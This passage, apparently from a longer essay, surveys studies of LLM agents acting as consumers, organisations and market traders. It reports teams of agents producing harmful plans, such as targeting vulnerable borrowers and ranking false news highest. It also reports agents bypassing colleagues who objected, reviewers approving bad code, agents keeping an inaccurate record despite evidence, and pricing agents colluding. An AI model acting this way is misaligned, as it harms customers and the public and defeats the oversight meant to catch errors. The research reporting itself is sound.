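Imitating human emotions is harder. When Tak and colleagues told a model to act as if it were mildly afraid, it rejected every gamble, whereas frightened people usually become more cautious. Changing the model's internal activity instead gave more human-like results, but less reliably. The reasoning that makes a model more consistent can also make it a worse substitute for a person. Without induced emotion, the reasoning model weighed gains and losses almost equally, while people typically give losses more weight.

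Models also vary too little. In the test with 100 points, GPT-3.5's preferences were almost the same in every run, while people's varied widely. Telling the model that it was elderly, a young child or a college graduate made no significant difference. Simulating a thousand customers this way is close to counting one customer a thousand times, and so has the same problems as the representative consumer that Kirman criticised.

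Some systems instead give a model a particular person's description of their own tastes and use it to predict what that person would choose. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether the dollar values a model assigns in this way could come from a single stable utility function, and concludes that they could not. Even a model that passed this test could be consistently wrong about the person, and the only way to find out is to compare its choices with theirs.

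## Organisations and markets made of AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Companies have begun to split work among AI agents and to let agents trade with one another. Researchers can now give the same task to one copy of a model and to a team of copies to see what difference the organisation makes, an experiment Simon could not run on human organisations.

### The same model alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared AI organisations with individual agents on 12 tasks. In ten of them, a client asks a consultancy for a business plan. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, based these requests on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies, so an easy way to make money was also harmful. In one request, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that poor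 and minority borrowers bring in the most, through late fees and repeated refinancing.

The team's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final plan. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing, so it too had a reason to consider several points of view. Other language models then graded each plan from 1 to 7 on its business value and, separately, on how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The researchers call the second grade an ethics score.

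The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommends news stories from a collection in which false stories attract more views. The other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, given that treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging them. For both tasks, the researchers ran the programs and counted the views, false stories, costs and missed cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on the seven-point scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals earned almost full marks for ethics. Excluding all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

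Shen and colleagues give scores from 0 to 1 for the responses to the bank's request. The single agent got 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team got 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent declined to target vulnerable borrowers and offered a programme to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes, selling them loans that refinance after 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

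A model that grades ethics might give higher scores to cautious language, so Shen and colleagues had members of the public rate 74 of the plans by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters weren't told whether a team had written the plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave plans by single agents an average of 0.72 and plans by teams 0.38, while the model graders gave the same plans 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each plan.

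Both scores measure the organisation's output, but by different standards. The team met the client's goal better but followed the developer's rules less well, so someone who looked only at the business score would call it the more rational of the two.

### How a team loses a rule that its members know

One of the two explanations Shen and colleagues found in the transcripts is the division of work. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but an agent assigned to project the bank's fee income did so without raising any. Simon described how employees come to identify with their unit's goals. These agents don't need to develop such loyalty, because their instructions contain only the sub-task.

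In an extreme example from the news task, a single agent wrote a program that lowered a story's score by up to 70% if the story looked false. Its 50 recommendations drew 2.7 million views, and 20% of them were false. In the team, one agent wrote a guide that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the stories most likely to be false at the top. The team's recommendations were 88% false and drew 4.1 million views. This looks more like a mistake than a decision to accept false stories for more views, since neither agent noticed that the code contradicted the guide.

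The other explanation is that willing agents work around unwilling ones. When an agent objected to a plan, the others ignored its emails, later stopped writing to it, and went ahead without it. If each agent independently refuses 30% of harmful jobs, a team of five that carries on as long as any agent is willing refuses only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The redundancy that keeps von Neumann's computer working when a component fails is dangerous here, because it lets the team carry out a harmful job after some of its agents have refused.

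Facts can also get lost in a team. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, from the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a simulated repair company whose five agents deal with an outage at a medical customer. The finance agent's note leaves out the decision that caused the delay, the engineering agent builds on that note, and the operations agent builds on engineering's. March and Simon called this uncertainty absorption. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened but kept to their story, and the billing system recorded the customer's compensation clock as stopped when it should have been running.

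A single agent in the same scenario kept the record accurate. The author had tried several other scenarios in which the team did not drift, so the example shows only that drift can happen. In one of those scenarios, every agent could read and edit the same lasting memo, which suggests that the drift came partly from differences in what each agent could see.

### Trying to close the gap

Each programmer in the software team needed a colleague's approval, but reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the code. In one run, an agent that had itself written a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's method that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues conclude that simple forms of review do not close the gap.

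The team's structure also had only a small effect. The researchers drew 90 consultancies at random, each with 3 to 16 agents, and compared hierarchies, flat teams and teams built around a hub. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more than the structure.

A newer model made the largest difference, but only for some of the work. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

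| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount with the newer model, so the gap between them did not change. OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and teams of GPT-5 Mini did worse at business, partly because the agents could not format their emails correctly.

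The cause therefore lies in both the agents and the organisation. Opus 4.1 behaved differently in a team than alone, so the organisation matters, but the same organisation behaved well in most tasks when its agents were Opus 4.5. Shen and colleagues claim only that a model's good behaviour alone does not guarantee good behaviour in a team. They chose tasks that set profit against ethics, so a company can't use their results to estimate how often an ordinary team of agents will behave badly.

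### Groups that overturn their members' preferences

A group can depart from its members' preferences even when it has no work to divide. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents play a simple game. In each meeting, two agents drawn at random each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The agents aren't asked to agree as a group, but after enough meetings they nearly always all settle on the same word.

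The researchers tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B) on 11 pairs of words. They compared the word that an agent tends to choose before interacting with others with the word that a group of 24 agents settles on. Some groups strengthened their members' initial preference. Others developed a strong preference although their members had started with none. In a few cases, the group settled on the word that its members had initially chosen less often. All four models had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his".

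Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but the larger the group, the more often it settled on "African".

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Group size can also determine whether a reversal happens. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of six or more tended to prefer "gay".

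A made-up example shows how a group can reverse its members' initial preference. Suppose 60% of agents first choose word A and the rest choose B. An agent that chose A and met B switches to B 90% of the time, while an agent that chose B and met A switches to A only 30% of the time. In a large group, 36% of agents choose A and meet A, and keep it. Another 24% choose A and meet B, and a tenth of them keep A. A further 24% choose B and meet A, and three tenths of them switch to A. After one round, A's share is 36 + 2.4 + 7.2 = 45.6%, and it keeps falling until no agent uses A. In a group of two, A still wins 38% of the time, mainly because both agents choose it at the start in 36% of cases. A can therefore win by chance in a small group, but in a large one the switching rates decide the outcome.

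Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group's choice differs from its members' first preferences. The groups did very well at the game itself, since nearly all of them learned to coordinate.

The behaviour of individual agents explains more of the group's choice than the word "collective" suggests. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of its memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. The simulations closely matched groups of live models. The group's choice can be predicted from the agents' responses to every possible history and the rule for pairing them, but not from an agent's first choice. This fits List and Pettit's view that the members and the way they are organised together determine what a group thinks. Real groups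 will be harder to predict because they mix different models and their agents have more than two words to choose from.

### Teams that do worse than their best member

Flint and colleagues cite earlier studies in which groups of language models did better than single ones. In some, pairs of agents that debated a question gave more accurate answers, and in others small groups reached their goals more effectively by dividing the work. Shen's teams also had advantages, such as trying a wider range of methods on the sepsis task than single agents, which mostly stuck to the simplest kind of prompt.

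A harder test for a team is to do as well as its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gave teams of agents difficult knowledge tests and group exercises, such as ranking the equipment that would best help people survive a crash. One agent in each team knew more than the others, and the agents could discuss the problem freely, with no fixed roles or voting rule. The teams consistently did worse than their expert, by up to 41.1% on the knowledge tests, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert.

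The main problem was therefore using the expert's knowledge rather than finding the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, more so in larger teams. Majority voting has the same weakness. If one member is right 95% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority is right only 82% of the time, so the team would do better to let the expert decide. Three equally good members would gain from a vote, as von Neumann's components do.

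The habit of compromising also made the teams harder to mislead when one member was trying to sabotage the answer. A team that always followed its supposed expert would be misled if the expert was the saboteur. Whether compromise is sensible depends on how sure the team can be about its members. Here the researchers had named the expert correctly, so the teams' procedure was poor. The fault lay mostly in how the agents treated one another's opinions, though a rule giving the expert the final word would have got round it.

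### Shopping through agents

In a market, the agents work for different people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft researchers built, in which each customer and each business has its own agent. In the larger version, 100 customers want meals or building work from 300 businesses. A customer's agent can search, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay. It learns from the messages what a business charges and whether the business has, say, outdoor seating.

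A customer who gets everything they asked for receives a value equal to twice the average price of the items. If anything is missing, the value is zero. Suppose a meal costs 10 on average, so the right meal is worth 20. A restaurant that meets every requirement for 11 leaves the customer 9 better off, and one that does so for 8 leaves them 12 better off. A restaurant that charges 7 but lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for leaves them 7 worse off.

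When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best suited its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. The totals were lower with an ordinary text search, but agents built on the leading companies' models still did better than a shopper who simply picks the cheapest business with the right menu.

When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Simon had noticed a similar effect in managers whose computers gave them too much data. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

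Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Bansal and colleagues reported that this gave reply speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offer quality. The behaviour only superficially resembles satisficing, because the agents were told to find the lowest price that met all the requirements, and a satisficer with a suitable standard would reject a poor first offer. If a restaurant can win customers by answering a second sooner, it has little reason to improve its food or lower its prices.

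The standard here is the customers' benefit, not allocative efficiency. A higher price alone does not reduce allocative efficiency. The market as a whole loses only when a customer buys a meal that fails to meet their needs, or when a kitchen with higher costs gets the order. The customers' total benefit does not separate these losses from the effect of high prices.

The result depends on both the agents and the marketplace. Models did much better when the search was better, though some did much better than others using the same search. A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by holding offers back for a minute and showing them together. The order of offers on the page might still affect which one an agent chooses, as it did when single models chose between identical portfolios.

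### Waiting for one more cent

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Vernon Smith's 1962 double auction with language models in place of students. The values of the 11 buyers and the costs of the 11 sellers ran from $0.75 to $3.25, so supply equalled demand at a price of $2.00, with six trades. Each trader knew only its own value or cost and the history of bids and offers. The market ran for five rounds of up to 300 turns each. On each turn, one randomly chosen trader could improve on the best bid or offer, or accept the other side's price.

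The table shows averages over ten runs. The spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of that price.

| Traders | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Spread, round 1 | Spread, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| Smith's human traders | – | – | 11.8 | 3.5 |

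Struski and colleagues give no efficiency for Smith's traders and did not run random traders in this market. In Gode and Sunder's markets, people and random traders barred from trading at a loss both reached about 99% efficiency. The comparison is rough because those markets had different values and slightly different rules. Still, GPT-5.4 averaged only 36% in its fourth round, a very poor result for an auction in which programs with no intelligence had done so well.

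The language models lost most of these gains by haggling. They usually improved a bid or an offer by one cent, which keeps the most profit if the other side gives in. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap between the best bid and the best offer had almost closed. Closing the gap between a $1.00 bid and a $3.00 offer takes about 200 one-cent steps, which leaves little time for other trades in a round of 300 turns. GPT-5.4 agents averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round, when six would have realised all the gains.

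A trader that bids at random cannot hold out for a slightly better price. Suppose the best bid is $1.90, the best offer is $2.10, and the next to bid is a buyer who values the unit at $3.00. If this buyer bids at random between zero and $3.00, the bid has a 30% chance of reaching $2.10 and producing a trade. A GPT-5.4 agent in the same position would probably bid $1.91, one cent above the best bid, which would not produce a trade.

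The agents were trying to maximise profit, as instructed, and each gained by letting someone else close the gap. But when they all waited, many made no trade and no profit. They also bargained badly in other ways, so they were not simply too rational for the market. When the other side had made the first offer of the experiment, GPT-5.4 agents almost always opened at their own value or cost, which left them no profit if the other side accepted.

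The smallest model produced the most efficient market. The experiment included only three models and was not designed to test the effect of size, so this is weak evidence that more capable traders do worse. It is, however, another case in which more capable individuals did not make a better system.

Here too, both the agents and the rules contributed to the poor result. The same kind of auction works well with people, so the agents' habits matter. But the rules allowed one-cent improvements and ended the round after a number of turns that the agents did not know. With a ten-cent minimum, the gap would close ten times as fast. Struski and colleagues also allow that the markets might reach equilibrium with more time, though a slower market wastes more before it gets there.

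Another kind of double auction rules out haggling. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), three buyers and three sellers each submit a single price without seeing anyone else's. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest offer, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on for as long as the bid is at least as high as the offer. Each pair trades at the midpoint of their two prices. This prevents stalling, but traders can't revise their prices if they fail to trade. If a buyer who values a unit at 10 bids 6, and a seller whose cost is 4 asks for 7, they lose a possible combined gain of 6.

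### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' agents may also keep prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let language models set the prices of competing sellers. The agents could see past prices but could not talk to one another, and nobody told them to collude. They soon charged more than sellers would at a competitive equilibrium. Small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how far prices rose above that level, so repeated competition among a few sellers was not the only cause. Later studies report that agents divide markets among themselves and that sellers in a double auction keep prices high.

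These studies compare the market's price with the price that competition should produce. Struski and colleagues point out that a gap between the two does not necessarily indicate collusion. In the last round of their auction, the average price was $2.13 with GPT-5.4 mini and $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, against an equilibrium price of $2.00. They attribute these higher prices to the agents' failure to reach equilibrium, not to collusion. With GPT-5.4 the average was $1.82, and collusion among sellers would not be expected to push the price below equilibrium. Buyers and sellers in the auction both moved in one-cent steps as an ordinary way of bargaining, although some researchers have treated repeated one-cent price cuts as a sign of collusion.

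Suppose AI agents run the two water companies from Cournot's example, and the price is 60 instead of the competitive 40. The agents may have learned that a price cut would start a price war, or they may not have worked out that a cut would raise their own profits. An investigator could lower one company's price and see whether the other cuts its price in response and later raises it again. That pattern would suggest that the threat of a price war is keeping prices high. Customers pay 60 in either case, but the remedies differ, because better reasoning might correct the mistake but could make collusion more stable.

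### Matching agents by a rule

Economists have designed rules for markets without prices, such as the assignment of pupils to schools. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether such rules work when AI agents act for the participants.

The best-known rule is deferred acceptance. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal want places at three schools with one place each.

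| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann prefers** | South | North | West |
| **Ben prefers** | North | South | West |
| **Cal prefers** | North | South | West |
| **North's priority** | Ann | Cal | Ben |
| **South's priority** | Ben | Ann | Cal |

Ann applies to South, and Ben and Cal apply to North. North provisionally keeps Cal and rejects Ben. Ben applies to South, which keeps him and rejects Ann. Ann applies to North, which keeps her and rejects Cal. Cal applies to South, is rejected, and ends up at West. Nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking under this rule. The result is also stable, meaning no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have.

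But Ann and Ben both have their second choice and would rather swap. The swap would not hurt Cal, so the result is not Pareto optimal for the students. The swap would not be stable, however, because Cal prefers North to West, and North ranks Cal above Ben. A modified rule called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance cancels Cal's claim to North, because Cal held that place only long enough to displace Ben. It then runs the procedure again, and Ann and Ben get their first choices. Under the modified rule, however, a student can sometimes gain by lying.

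Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents in markets of this kind, with five participants on each side and 100 trials of each setting. In some markets, the agents submitted rankings and a rule determined the result. In others, they negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. When the rule was deferred acceptance, the result was stable in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, no setting produced stable results in more than 60% of trials. When they could choose whom to approach, a few settings reached 99% or 100%, but most were well below that.

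The most dependable rule for efficiency puts the students in a random order and lets each take the best school left. At least 99% of its results were Pareto optimal for the students, compared with at most 46% for negotiation with random partners. The models were the same throughout, so these differences come from the rules.

The agents also submitted their true rankings more often than people had in a similar experiment. Under deferred acceptance, where lying never helps, agents did so 95% of the time and people about 55%. Under the modified rule, where lying can help, the figures were 87% and about 70%. The agents were therefore more honest when lying could not help, as the theory predicts, while people were less honest. Agents that lied under the modified rule often left themselves worse off.

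The agents' behaviour matched theory less closely under a third rule, top trading cycles, which lets students exchange their priorities. Lying never helps under this rule either, but Gemini agents typically told the truth only 70% to 90% of the time. In some job-market settings, fewer than half of the results were efficient. Averaged over all the markets, 60% of results were efficient when the prompt described jobs and 67% when it described schools, although the problem was otherwise identical. The results therefore still depend on how well the agents understand the rule and on how the prompt is worded.

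Some agents named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither. They may have been recalling a textbook instead of working out the answer, so they could be less honest under an unfamiliar rule. Each agent was also given its client's true ranking, so the experiment did not test whether an agent might misunderstand which school its client wants and honestly report the wrong ranking.

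### What a simulated economy can establish

Some researchers want to simulate whole economies in this way. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design in which households, firms and banks each have their own money, debts and expectations. In each period they observe the economy, revise their expectations and act. The program checks that they can afford what they have chosen, carries out the trades and calculates the new prices, which the agents observe in the next period. A government could test a tax in such a simulation before imposing it on people.

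Researchers hope to obtain prices and crises from the agents' behaviour instead of assuming them. Han and colleagues find in their survey that researchers still rarely both keep a simulation in line with real data and validate its economic mechanisms.

As with Becker's random consumers, a simulated economy could predict total bread sales correctly even if its households chose quite differently from real ones. It might then be wrong about how much a bread tax would hurt people. Trusting its answer would require comparing simulated and real households one decision at a time. The auction experiment gives a reason for caution, because the models failed to reproduce one of the most reliable results about human traders. Adding more copies of the same model would not help, because they would share its errors.

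Simulations give more reliable evidence when they compare rules. If the same agents with the same preferences reach stable results far more often under deferred acceptance than through negotiation, the difference comes from the rule, at least for those agents. Simulations can also disprove general claims. A single team that behaves worse than its members refutes the claim that good agents always make a good organisation, though it doesn't show how common such teams are.

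These experiments are most directly useful for markets that will consist of AI agents. A company that plans to let agents trade on its platform can test the same models that will trade there, so it need not ask whether they resemble people. But it would have to repeat the test whenever the models change. In Shen's consultancy, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 removed nine tenths of the ethics gap, though the next replacement may not be an improvement. The company also has to test the agents in groups as large as those that will trade, because the Llama agents that preferred one word when alone settled on the other in groups of six.
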